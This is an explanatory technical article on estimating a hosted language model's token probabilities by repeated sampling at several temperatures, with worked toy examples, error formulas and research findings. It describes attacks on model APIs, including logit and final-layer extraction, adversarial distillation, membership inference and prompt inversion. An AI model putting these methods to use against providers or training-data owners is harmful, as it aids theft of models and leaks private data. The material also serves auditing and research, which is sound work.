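# Estimating a hosted language model's output probabilities by repeated sampling at different temperatures

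## What a hosted language model computes and what its API returns

A hosted language model runs on its provider's computers, and customers send it prompts and receive text through an application programming interface (API). At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Many APIs return only the text, not the probabilities. But the text usually comes from a random draw, so someone who sends the same prompt many times and counts the answers can estimate the probabilities behind them. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is, and sampling at several temperatures makes it possible to estimate the probabilities of rarer tokens too. Researchers and auditors use these estimates. Competitors and people looking for private data also use them, which is part of why providers restrict what their APIs return.

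### From a prompt to one token

A model generates text from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, explains how the model scores these tokens at each step. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The model's layers mix information from earlier positions into later ones, so the vector at the last position, h, can reflect the whole prompt. The model also has a learned vector w_i for every token i in the vocabulary. That token's raw score, or logit, is z_i = w_i · h + b_i, the dot product of the two vectors plus a learned constant.

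Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i(T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here T is the temperature, and the full set of p_i is the next-token distribution. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels, so only differences between logits matter. We can therefore describe each token by its logit gap Δ, the top token's logit minus its own, measured in nats (natural-log units). The top token is exp(Δ/T) times as likely as a token with gap Δ.

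Take a toy model with four tokens which, after the prompt "The sky is", gives them the invented logits 12, 10, 7 and 2.

| Token | Logit gap Δ | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0 | 0.982 | 0.876 | 0.686 |
| clear | 2 | 0.018 | 0.118 | 0.253 |
| falling | 5 | 0.00004 | 0.0059 | 0.056 |
| seven | 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.00004 | 0.0046 |

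Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 halves every gap between the tokens' log probabilities, and the least likely token's probability increases proportionally the most. The main reason to sample at high temperature is that unlikely tokens appear more often. "Seven" should appear about once in 25,000 draws at T = 1 and about once in 216 at T = 2.

To pick a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and generates a random number in that range. At T = 1, "blue" covers 0 to 0.876 and "clear" covers 0.876 to 0.994, so a random number of 0.91 selects "clear". The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation. A draw is one sampled output, whether it comes from its own request or from a batch of parallel completions. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and Hydari and Iqbal note that implementations usually take the most likely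 token at this setting.

The tail of a distribution is the set of tokens that are each very unlikely. A real vocabulary has thousands of them, and together they can hold a noticeable share of the probability. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely. If there are two tokens and their logits differ by 0.1, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.525 and 0.475, and a tiny change in the model can change which one is more likely.

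### Settings between the logits and the caller

Providers rarely sample from the plain softmax distribution over the whole vocabulary. Many truncate it first, dropping unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) gives the general order of operations: apply the temperature, truncate, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, then draw.

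In the toy example, top-k with k = 2 gives "blue" a probability of 0.881 and "clear" 0.119, and "falling" will never appear, however many samples are drawn. Top-p is harder to handle because the set of tokens it keeps depends on the temperature. With p = 0.95, it keeps only "blue" and "clear" at T = 1, where their combined probability is 0.994. At T = 2 their combined probability is only 0.939, so top-p also keeps "falling".

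A logit bias is a number that the caller adds to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives a permitted range of −100 to 100. A bias of +3 on "clear" would put its logit one nat above that of "blue" and raise its probability at T = 1 from 0.118 to 0.730. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) reports that a single learned set of biases improved scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks without changing the model's weights.

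Some APIs also return logprobs, the natural logarithms of token probabilities, for a few tokens at each position. At T = 1, the four toy tokens have logprobs of −0.13, −2.13, −5.13 and −10.13, and the differences between these equal the logit gaps. A user who can read two tokens' logprobs can therefore subtract them to find the logit gap without sampling.

Prefill is text that the caller places at the start of the model's answer, so that sampling begins at a chosen point. After the prefill "My rating is", the next token should be the rating. If an API does not accept prefill, an instruction in the prompt can partly replace it. The prompt in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, includes an instruction to begin the response with a digit from 0 to 5.

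Hidden reasoning is harder to work around. Many recent models write a long passage of reasoning before the visible answer, and the API does not return that passage in full. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a study of how well language models simulate coin flips, notes that the answer's token probabilities are then conditional on that reasoning, not on the prompt alone. Each draw may follow a different passage, so counts over many draws estimate the answer's average probability across passages. That average is a good description of how the model behaves, but it no longer follows the softmax formula with a single set of logits.

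### Levels of access

How much a caller can learn, and how many queries it takes, depends mostly on which of these settings the API exposes. The levels below are ordered from most to least revealing.

| Level | What the caller controls | What the API returns at each position |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | Prompt | A score for every token in the vocabulary |
| Top-k logprobs with logit bias | Prompt and biases | The chosen token, and logprobs for the k most likely |
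| Logit bias alone | Prompt and biases | The chosen token |
| Text with adjustable temperature | Prompt and temperature | The chosen token |
| Text at a fixed temperature | Prompt | The chosen token |

(The k in "top-k logprobs" counts the tokens the API reports. It is separate from top-k truncation, which limits the tokens the model can choose.)

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) described the upper three levels in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They treated access to all logits as a teaching device because they knew of no production API that offered it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model locally has this access, so these models are the natural choice for testing an estimation method against the true probabilities.

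Top-k logprobs alone omit the probabilities of all other tokens. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the omitted probability on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. On average, 0.176 of the total probability fell outside the 20 most likely tokens. The caller knows the size of that remainder but not how it is divided among some 150,000 other tokens. With a logit bias, the caller can recover the missing probabilities by raising any token into the reported list. Carlini and colleagues combined top-k logprobs with logit bias to recover complete sets of logits.

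Repeated sampling matters most at the two text-only levels. Carlini and colleagues mention that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings "could also leak logit values through a series of queries", though they did not build that attack. If the temperature is fixed, the caller can still estimate the probabilities of likely tokens from their counts, but needs 25,000 draws on average to see a token like "seven" once. The APIs in Liu and colleagues' overview range from those that report 20 probabilities and allow adjustable decoding to those that return only text and have fixed decoding settings.

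Evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities use a coarser scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies queries and outputs as black-box access, and logprobs as grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the model's internals. Repeated sampling is therefore a slow way to approximate grey-box information through a black-box interface.

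### Why providers began to hide logprobs

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its API did not return logprobs, although several older models' APIs did. In a blog post that April, Witten guessed that the company wanted to hinder distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. He also reported that some disappointed users were already querying GPT-4 many times at high temperature to estimate the probabilities. As a shortcut, Witten tried asking the model for its own probabilities. He tested this on GPT-3.5, for which he had the real values, and it worked badly. The word the model listed first was actually the most probable one only about 55% of the time.

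OpenAI's statements at the time suggest that its chat API lacked logprobs because OpenAI hadn't finished adding them, although the distillation theory was plausible. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* listed logprobs among the last gaps in the chat API that the company was working to close. By December, OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) showed developers how to request them there.

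The evidence for a security motive is much stronger from 2024 onward. Carlini and colleagues, with OpenAI's permission, used logprobs and logit bias to extract the final layer of some of its models, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Access then narrowed again with reasoning models. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says the company's reasoning models have lacked logprobs since the first, o1-preview.

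### Who wants the distribution, and what a draw costs

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Four kinds of people want a hosted model's output distribution, and only some of them are attackers in the usual sense.

A competitor that wants to copy a model's abilities can train its own model on the first model's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this adversarial distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026) and says it often breaches the model's terms of use. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cited a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies had done this through over 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million interactions.

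Competitors may not need probabilities for this. Nie and colleagues' fine-tuning raised their small model's score on the mathematics test from 4.0% to 44.6%, and they measured how much of that gain a student model could recover. Training on top-k scores for the same kind of problem recovered 12% of the gain, training on full logits recovered 56%, and training on the teacher's written solutions recovered 96%. This is one small model on one main task, but it suggests that a competitor would mostly spend money on text and that hiding probabilities does little to stop them.

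A privacy attacker has more use for output probabilities. One common aim is membership inference, working out whether a particular text was in the training data. The text's estimated probability is evidence of whether it was. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) describes an attack that estimates these probabilities from samples alone. It works with whole words because the attacker does not know how the model splits text into tokens. Other attackers want the model to reproduce protected training text, or want to reconstruct a prompt that the operator has hidden, which is the goal in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025).

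An auditor may want a model's output probabilities to identify which model is behind an API or to check whether it has changed. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) considers a developer who suspects that someone else is serving a model derived from hers. Rough estimates are enough for her if they rank the probabilities in nearly the right order. A researcher may want to measure a model's uncertainty, or to see how it spreads its ratings over a scale, since a single answer shows only one rating.

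All four callers can send any prompt and repeat it, with any settings their level of access allows. They can also choose later prompts based on earlier answers, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* as a way to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. They do not see the weights. Carlini and colleagues also rule out side channels such as response times, and the same assumption is sensible here, so the caller learns only from the prompts and the returned output.

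Carlini and colleagues separate two costs, the tokens an attacker pays for and the queries that fit under the provider's rate limits. For one draw in its own request, the token bill is roughly

cost = a·L + b·(r + g)

where L is the length of the prompt, r the number of hidden reasoning tokens, g the number of visible output tokens, and a and b the prices of an input and an output token. Without hidden reasoning, a caller who needs only the next token can set g to 1, and a short prompt makes each draw very cheap. Parallel completions help with the rate limit. OpenAI's reference page allows up to 128 per request, though the company charges for the tokens generated in all of them.

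Hidden reasoning makes repeated sampling more expensive. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that customers pay for reasoning tokens even though the API does not show them. A reply in the forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. With 3,000 reasoning tokens per draw, 1,000 draws of a one-token answer would be billed as about 3 million output tokens instead of 1,000. Capping the output at one token would not help, because OpenAI's cap also counts reasoning tokens and the model would stop before it reached an answer.

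## Estimating token probabilities by repeating one prompt

To estimate a next-token distribution at a single temperature, a caller fixes the prompt and every setting, limits the output to one token, and takes N draws. If token i appears c_i times, its estimated probability is

p̂_i = c_i / N

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment would equal the probability with which the API samples the token after any truncation.

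For example, this table shows invented but typical counts for 1,000 draws at T = 1 from the toy model above, whose four tokens have known probabilities.

| Token | True probability | Count | Estimate | Standard error | Draws needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.876 | 869 | 0.869 | 0.010 | 14 |
| clear | 0.118 | 124 | 0.124 | 0.010 | 744 |
| falling | 0.0059 | 7 | 0.007 | 0.0024 | about 17,000 |
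| seven | 0.00004 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | about 2.5 million |

At T = 1, the log ratio of two tokens' counts, ln(c_1/c_2), estimates the gap between their logits. For "clear" this gives ln(869/124) = 1.95, and the true gap is 2. The standard error of the estimate is roughly √(1/c_1 + 1/c_2), which is 0.10 here. For "falling" the estimate is 4.8 with a standard error of 0.4, and the true gap is 5. "Seven" never appeared, so its gap can't be estimated from the counts.

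### One token or a whole answer

One-token draws use the fewest output tokens, and they work well when every possible answer starts with a different token. Numbers often don't meet this condition. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to turn phrases such as "highly likely" into a number from 0 to 100. Some models split numbers into digits, so the probability of "1" as the first token also includes the answers 10 to 19 and 100. For open models, the researchers corrected this by subtracting the probability that another digit follows, which took 101 model calls per prompt.

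A caller who sees only text can estimate an answer's probability by sampling complete responses and counting how often that answer appears. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) does this for classification, scoring each label by the share of n generations that match it. Counting also works for answers that are several tokens long. Logprobs are awkward for these because, as *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out, an API reports them only along the sequence the model chose, not along alternative sequences.

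Counting whole answers requires a rule for deciding which responses give the same answer. Some models write "The answer is 100" instead of "100", so Belem and colleagues took the first number between 0 and 100 in each response. They counted responses with no such number as a separate category. Dropping those responses would have inflated the share of every other answer.

Counting whole answers stops working for long passages because the same passage almost never appears twice. Suppose a passage has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 given the ones before it. The passage has a probability of 0.00001, and estimating that to within 10% takes about 10 million draws. If the API accepts prefill, the caller can instead estimate each token's probability separately by supplying the tokens before it, then multiply the five estimates. For the same precision, this needs about 4,500 draws per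 token, or 22,500 in total.

Parallel completions are the quickest way to collect many draws from one prompt. With 128 completions per request, 1,000 draws take eight requests. But the error formulas below assume independent draws, and completions in the same request may share one computation of the logits. If different servers produce slightly different logits, all 128 completions could share the same deviation. Sending several batches at different times is a sensible compromise, provided the caller records each draw's batch.

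### How many draws to take

The standard error of p̂ is

√(p(1−p)/N)

so halving the error takes four times as many draws. For rare tokens the error relative to p matters more, and this is √((1−p)/(pN)). A relative error of 10% therefore needs N = 100(1−p)/p draws. That is 1,900 draws at p = 0.05, but 99,900 at p = 0.001. (Sampling at a higher temperature can reduce the second number.)

In both cases, the token appears about 100 times. Callers who don't know p in advance can therefore keep drawing until the rarest token they care about has appeared 100 times. Stopping on an appearance of that token makes c/N slightly too high, and (c−1)/(N−1) corrects this.

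The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when the count is small. "Falling" has a count of seven in the table, and an exact binomial interval for its probability runs from about 0.003 to 0.014, so the true value could be less than half the estimate or about twice as large.

### Tokens that never appear

A token can have a nonzero probability and still never appear in the sample. If its probability is p, the chance that it is missing from all N draws is (1−p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. A caller who sees no "seven" in 1,000 draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that its probability is below 0.003. This bound is loose, since the true probability is about 75 times smaller.

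The 3/N bound also applies only to a token that the caller picked before looking at the results. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a bound that holds for all of them at once is about 14.5/N. Even so, thousands of unseen tokens could each be below this bound and together hold a large share of the probability.

The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen tokens' combined probability is the number of tokens that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of draws, N. If 1,000 draws of a story's first token include 40 tokens that appeared once each, the tokens not yet seen have a combined probability of about 0.04. This is because a draw removed at random is missing from the other 999 only if its token appeared once in the full set, which happens 4% of the time. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/N.

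Good–Turing cannot be used to identify which tokens hold the missing probability. Adding one to every token's count, a common fix for zero counts, works badly with a large vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 1,000 draws, the added counts would outnumber the real ones by 100 to 1.

### Error in the whole distribution

Total variation distance is a measure of how far an estimated distribution is from the true one. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and it equals the largest error the estimate could make about any group of tokens. With k possible tokens, its expected value is at most

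½√((k−1)/N)

The bound follows from adding up the standard errors of the k tokens, whose sum is largest when all are equally likely. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes 500 draws for a rating from 0 to 5, 10,000 for a number from 0 to 100, and about 10 million for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

Most next-token distributions are far from uniform, so the actual error is usually smaller than the bound. For the toy model with 1,000 draws, the bound is 0.027, but adding up the four tokens' standard errors gives an expected error of at most 0.012. The bound is most useful for planning, before the caller knows anything about the distribution.

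Entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, measures how spread out a distribution is, and researchers often use it to measure a model's uncertainty. Entropy computed from counts is also too low on average. With k possible answers and N draws, the shortfall is roughly (k−1)/(2N) nats when N is much larger than k, or about 0.05 nats for 101 possible answers and 1,000 draws.

Entropy estimated from few draws can be far too low. A single draw always gives an entropy of zero, and N draws can never give more than ln N. Ten draws give at most 2.3 nats, even if the model chooses evenly among 101 numbers and the true entropy is 4.6. Adding (s−1)/(2N) to the estimate, where s is the number of different tokens seen, removes part of the bias, but too little when many tokens remain unseen.

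*Certain but not Probable?* explains that entropy computed from an API's logprobs also tends to be too low, because the API reports only the top 20 tokens. Repeating the request doesn't reduce this bias, although taking more draws does reduce the bias in entropy estimated from counts.

### When a few draws per prompt are enough

These numbers apply to a caller who wants one accurate distribution. Many uses need only an average over many prompts, and random errors on different prompts tend to cancel. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model answers "yes" across a large set of questions, and can make 1,000 draws. If the probability of "yes" averages 0.5 and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, one draw on each of 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 0.016, compared with 0.033 for ten draws on each of 100 questions. With one draw per question, the researcher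 learns almost nothing about any individual question.

Other uses need only a ranking. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* includes an experiment on OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. The researchers took 3 million prefixes of 16 tokens from that data. For each prefix, they estimated the probability of only the token that came next in the training text, using the share of draws that matched it. They then ranked the prefixes by this estimate and compared that ranking with the ranking by true probability.

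The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which compares only the order of values, was 0.71 with one draw per prefix, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. The comparison is across prefixes, so it does not show that sixteen draws recover the order of the tokens after a single prompt. With one draw, each estimate can only be 0 or 1. The correlation can still reach 0.71, probably because many continuations in ordinary text are either nearly certain or very unlikely, and one draw is usually enough to distinguish the two.

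A ranking is enough here because the provenance test checks only whether the model gives higher probabilities to text from later in training. The test's p-values were 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ for one, four and sixteen draws. Smaller p-values are stronger evidence, so four draws did better than one. Sixteen did slightly worse than four, but this could easily be chance, with only one reported result for each setting.

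Even a few draws per prefix can add up to a huge total. The same researchers estimated the cost of a test on 8 million eight-token passages, with one output token drawn at each of seven positions. At May 2025 prices for a small commercial model, the 56 million draws would cost $179.20. Nearly every draw has a different prefix, so parallel completions would not help, and rate limits could be a bigger obstacle than the price.

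### Estimating the probability of a text

Averages are less forgiving when they involve logarithms. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, estimate a text's log-perplexity, which is the average negative log probability per token. A low value means that the model finds the text predictable. At each position n of a text with L tokens, they give the model the prompt and the preceding tokens, take m draws, and compute the share p̂_n that match the actual next token. The estimate is

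−(1/L) Σ ln p̂_n

They also compute the entropy of the m draws at each position and average it over the text. If the model wrote the text, the text's log-perplexity should be close to this average entropy, which is the basis of their detection test.

Although p̂ is unbiased, −ln p̂ overestimates −ln p by about (1−p)/(2pm) on average, or 0.045 nats for p = 0.1 and m = 100. A longer text does not reduce this bias, because the bias has the same sign at every position. If the actual token never appears in the m draws, the estimate of −ln p is infinite. This is common with few draws; for example, a token with p = 0.05 is missing from ten draws about 60% of the time.

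Radvand and colleagues prove that enough draws make the estimate accurate if no possible token has a probability below some fixed minimum. They require m ≥ ln(2L/δ)/(2ε²) draws per position, where δ is the accepted chance of failure and ε is at most 1/(2K) for a vocabulary of K tokens. For K = 100,000, L = 200 and δ = 0.01, this is more than 200 billion draws per position, so the theorem is no practical guide to how many draws to buy.

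The experiments in a 2026 revision of the paper are more informative. They compare estimates from 10, 100 and 1,000 draws per position with exact probabilities, using three open models and three kinds of text. For five of the nine combinations of model and text, the table gives the share of model-written texts that the test detected while wrongly flagging at most 1% of human-written ones.

| Text and model | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | Exact probabilities |
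|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| News, Llama 3 8B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| News, GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 3 8B | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Wikipedia, Qwen 32B | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

For stories, ten draws were enough for the other two models to reach 1.00. For Wikipedia text, 1,000 draws recovered only about half of the detection rate in the two cases shown. Radvand and colleagues suggest that human and model continuations are very similar in short factual passages, so small errors in the probabilities matter more. At 1,000 draws per position, checking a 200-token text takes 200,000 draws.

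*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* smooths the counts so that it needs fewer draws. It uses 100 draws per word in most tests on open models and only 10 where API costs mattered. It adds a small constant before taking the logarithm, to avoid infinite values. It also counts a drawn word that is similar in meaning to the target as a partial match, with weight exp((s−1)/τ), where s is the cosine similarity of the two words' embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) and τ sets how quickly the weight falls as similarity decreases. With s = 0.8 and τ = 0.2, a near-synonym counts as 0.37 of a match.

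This makes the scores more stable, but they are no longer probabilities of particular words. If a model always outputs "glad" and never "happy", the smoothed score for "happy" will still be well above zero. The smoothed scores are acceptable for membership inference, which needs to compare texts with each other, but they would mislead someone trying to recover logit gaps.

### When one distribution has to be accurate

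Recovering logit gaps, or measuring how a model spreads its ratings on one question, requires the full number of draws on a single prompt. In 2024, Belem and colleagues wanted each model's distribution over the 101 numbers and judged that sampling it faithfully would take "hundreds or even thousands of calls". This is consistent with the total variation bound, which requires 2,500 draws to reach 0.1. Their main experiment had 840 prompts, from 60 statements and 14 uncertainty phrases, so 2,500 draws on each would have taken 2.1 million calls per model.

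For models without logprobs, the researchers used only one answer per prompt at temperature 0. This hides how much a model's answers vary. For some models, the middle half of the temperature-0 answers covered a range up to 13 times narrower than that of human answers. When they switched to temperature 1, this range widened by 35.3 points on the 100-point scale for GPT-4o but barely changed for GPT-4. The temperature-0 results alone could not have shown this difference between the two models.

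Fewer calls might have been enough for the part of the study in which the researchers pooled the answers to all 60 statements for each phrase and grouped them in steps of five. Ten draws per statement at temperature 1 would have taken 8,400 calls per model and given 600 answers per phrase, enough to lower the bound for the pooled distribution to about 0.09. Ten draws would not have given an accurate distribution for any single statement, because they could easily miss an answer that the model gives 10% of the time.

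## Choosing temperatures and combining the samples

At T = 1, the log ratio of two tokens' counts estimates the gap between their logits. At any other temperature it estimates the gap divided by T, because the top token is exp(Δ/T) times as likely as a token with gap Δ. The caller therefore multiplies by T:

Δ̂_i = T · ln(c_top/c_i)

Here c_top and c_i are the counts of the top token and token i. The other tokens' logits cancel out of the ratio, so the caller doesn't need to know them.

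Suppose 1,000 draws from the four-token toy model at T = 2 include 686 of "blue" and 5 of "seven". The estimated gap for "seven" is 2·ln(686/5) = 9.8, and the true gap is 10. The 1,000 draws at T = 1 gave no estimate for this token.

Multiplying by T also multiplies the error. With expected counts in place of observed ones, the standard error of the estimate is

T · √((1/p_i + 1/p_top)/N)

where p_i and p_top are the two probabilities at temperature T. For "seven" in this example it is about 0.9. The estimate is also slightly too high on average when c_i is small, by roughly T/(2c_i). Adding ½ to both counts removes most of this bias.

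### How temperature affects the number of draws

When token i is much rarer than the top token, the standard error is close to T/√c_i. Measuring a gap to within ±0.1 (one standard error) therefore takes about 100 appearances of the token at T = 1, 400 at T = 2 and 2,500 at T = 5. A higher temperature saves draws only if it increases the token's probability by a larger factor than it increases the number of appearances needed.

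The table gives the number of draws needed to measure the gap for "seven" to ±0.1. The middle column is for the four-token model, and the last column is for the same model with 100,000 tail tokens added, each with a gap of 20.

| Temperature | Draws, four tokens | Draws, with 100,000 tail tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| 1.7 | 142,000 | 223,000 |
| 2 | 87,000 | 358,000 |
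| 3 | 45,000 | 3.4 million |
| 4 | 42,000 | 14 million |
| 5 | 46,000 | 38 million |

Without the tail, there is a simple rule for the best temperature. The number of draws is roughly proportional to T²/p_i, and p_i = exp(−Δ/T)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−Δ_j/T) over all tokens j. If Z hardly changes with temperature, the caller only has to minimise T²·exp(Δ/T). Its derivative is (2T − Δ)·exp(Δ/T), which is zero at

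T = Δ/2

For a gap of 10, the rule gives T = 5. The true optimum in the four-token model is about 3.8, because Z grows a little with temperature, but T = 5 needs only 10% more draws. For "clear", with a gap of 2, the rule gives T = 1, which is within 5% of the best possible. There is no reason to raise the temperature for a token that is already common.

### Why a large vocabulary lowers the best temperature

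With the tail included, T = 5 is a bad choice because it needs 38 million draws, about 15 times as many as T = 1.

The 100,000 tail tokens together receive 0.02% of the draws at T = 1, 76% at T = 2, and 99.9% at T = 5. Most draws at high temperature are therefore wasted on tokens the caller isn't trying to measure.

Raising the temperature can make the target token rarer. "Seven" appears about once in 890 draws at T = 2, but once in 13,500 at T = 5. As T grows without bound, every token's probability approaches one divided by the vocabulary size (*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, 2025). Here that is about 1 in 100,000, so "seven" would be rarer at a very high temperature than at T = 1, where it appears once in 25,000 draws.

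A better version of the rule takes the change in Z into account. The best temperature approximately satisfies

T = (Δ − m)/2

where m is the average logit gap of the tokens drawn at that temperature. If nearly all draws go to the top few tokens, m is small and the rule is close to Δ/2. As the tail takes over, m rises and the best temperature falls. With the 100,000 tail tokens, the optimum for "seven" is about T = 1.7. At that temperature the caller needs 223,000 draws, which is still 11 times fewer than at T = 1.

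### The tail in real models

The toy tail is artificial, since all its tokens have the same logit. In real models, the logits vary widely.

Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, measured this variation in ten open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They ran the models on passages from ten books and sorted the logits at each position from highest to lowest. The logit at rank r was close to

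z_(r) = μ − α·ln r

where μ depends on the passage. The average slope α was between 1.4 and 1.7 in all ten models. (A good fit to this curve is not itself remarkable, because sorted random numbers from a bell curve fit it about as well. Training mainly changes the slope, which was about 0.2 in the two models that the researchers also tested before training.)

Under this law, the probability of the token at rank r is proportional to r^(−α/T). When T is below α, these terms shrink fast enough that their sum stays bounded, however large the vocabulary is. When T is above α, the sum keeps growing with vocabulary size, and most draws come from the tail. The change should therefore happen at a temperature of roughly 1.4 to 1.7.

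For example, with α = 1.6 and a vocabulary of 100,000, a token with a gap of 10 would be at about rank 518. Measuring its gap to ±0.1 would take 5.0 million draws at T = 1, 1.5 million at T = 1.5, 2.7 million at T = 2 and 77 million at T = 5. The best temperature is about 1.5, which reduces the number of draws by a factor of 3.3 compared with T = 1. In the four-token model, the best temperature reduced it by a factor of 60.

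This calculation extends a curve fitted to the top 2,000 tokens to the whole vocabulary. Narashiman and colleagues tested a similar extension on four of the models, keeping the top 500 logits and filling in the rest from the fitted curve. The average total variation distance from the true distribution was only 0.02 to 0.04. But they ran that test at T = 1, and errors in the tail would matter more at higher temperatures.

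Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, describe the shape differently. In an example from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most logits formed a bell curve, and the top logit was about ten standard deviations above the average. They give 1.9 as a typical standard deviation, so the average token would have a gap of about 19 nats. The logarithmic law with α = 1.6 and 100,000 tokens gives an average gap of 17, so both descriptions put the tail at roughly the same distance.

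If the logits of 100,000 tokens follow a bell curve centred 19 below the top token's logit, with a standard deviation of 1.9, their combined probability is 0.3% of the top token's at T = 1, 70% at T = 1.5 and 12 times as large at T = 2. Tang and colleagues found that the top logit was closer to the bulk of the logits when the model was less certain. The best temperature is therefore probably lower for open-ended prompts than for prompts with one obvious answer.

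Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Before and After Temperature*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct respond to 500 creative prompts, with up to 300 tokens per response, and recorded the top logits at each position. At T = 0.8, 0.09% of the drawn tokens were outside the top 100, while at T = 1.5, 88% were outside the top 200.

The 88% figure probably overstates the problem for a caller who draws one token after a normal prompt. At T = 1.5 the responses became incoherent, so most of those tokens followed nonsense, after which a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Even so, the result is a good reason not to start with a high temperature.

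A caller can find a suitable temperature with a small pilot, such as 10,000 draws at each of T = 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2, if the API allows temperatures that high. The best temperature for token i is the one with the smallest T²·(1/p̂_i + 1/p̂_top). If token i appears too rarely in the pilot to compare temperatures, the caller can use a few tokens that are more common to see at what temperature the tail of unlikely tokens starts to take a large share of the probability.

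If a token never appears in N draws at temperature T, its probability at that temperature is below 3/N with 95% confidence, so its gap is above T·ln(N·p_top/3). For 1,000 draws from the toy model at T = 1, this puts the gap for "seven" above 5.7.

### Pooling draws from several temperatures

After a pilot, the caller has counts from several temperatures, and one set of logits should explain all of them. Maximum likelihood finds the logits that make the observed counts most probable. Let c_ik be the count of token i among N_k draws at temperature T_k. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is

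ℓ(z) = Σ_k [ Σ_i c_ik·z_i/T_k − N_k·ln Σ_j exp(z_j/T_k) ]

The first part is linear in the logits and the second subtracts a convex function, so the whole expression is concave. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and a standard optimiser will find the best fit from any starting point.

The counts for token i enter the formula only through

s_i = Σ_k c_ik/T_k

The quantity s_i is called a sufficient statistic because it contains everything in token i's counts that matters for the estimate. One appearance at T = 2 adds half as much to s_i as one at T = 1. At the best fit, each s_i equals its expected value under the fitted logits, Σ_k N_k·p_i(T_k)/T_k.

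The precision of the estimates comes from the Fisher information matrix,

I = Σ_k (N_k/T_k²)·(diag p_k − p_k p_kᵀ)

where p_k is the vector of token probabilities at T_k, and diag p_k is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, so the caller first fixes the top token's logit at zero and removes its row and column. The inverse of the remaining matrix gives the approximate variances of the estimated gaps. With one temperature, it gives the same standard error as the formula at the start of this section.

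The caller can fit a chosen set of tokens and ignore all other draws, because the probabilities conditional on a draw landing in that set still follow a softmax with the same logit gaps. Grouping the ignored tokens into a single "other" category would be a mistake, because their combined probability does not change with temperature the way one token's does.

This table shows the standard error of each gap for 200,000 draws from the toy model with its 100,000 tail tokens.

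| Draws | "clear" (gap 2) | "falling" (gap 5) | "seven" (gap 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at T = 1 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.35 |
| All at T = 1.7 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| All at T = 2 | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.13 |
| Half at T = 1, half at T = 2 | 0.009 | 0.033 | 0.18 |

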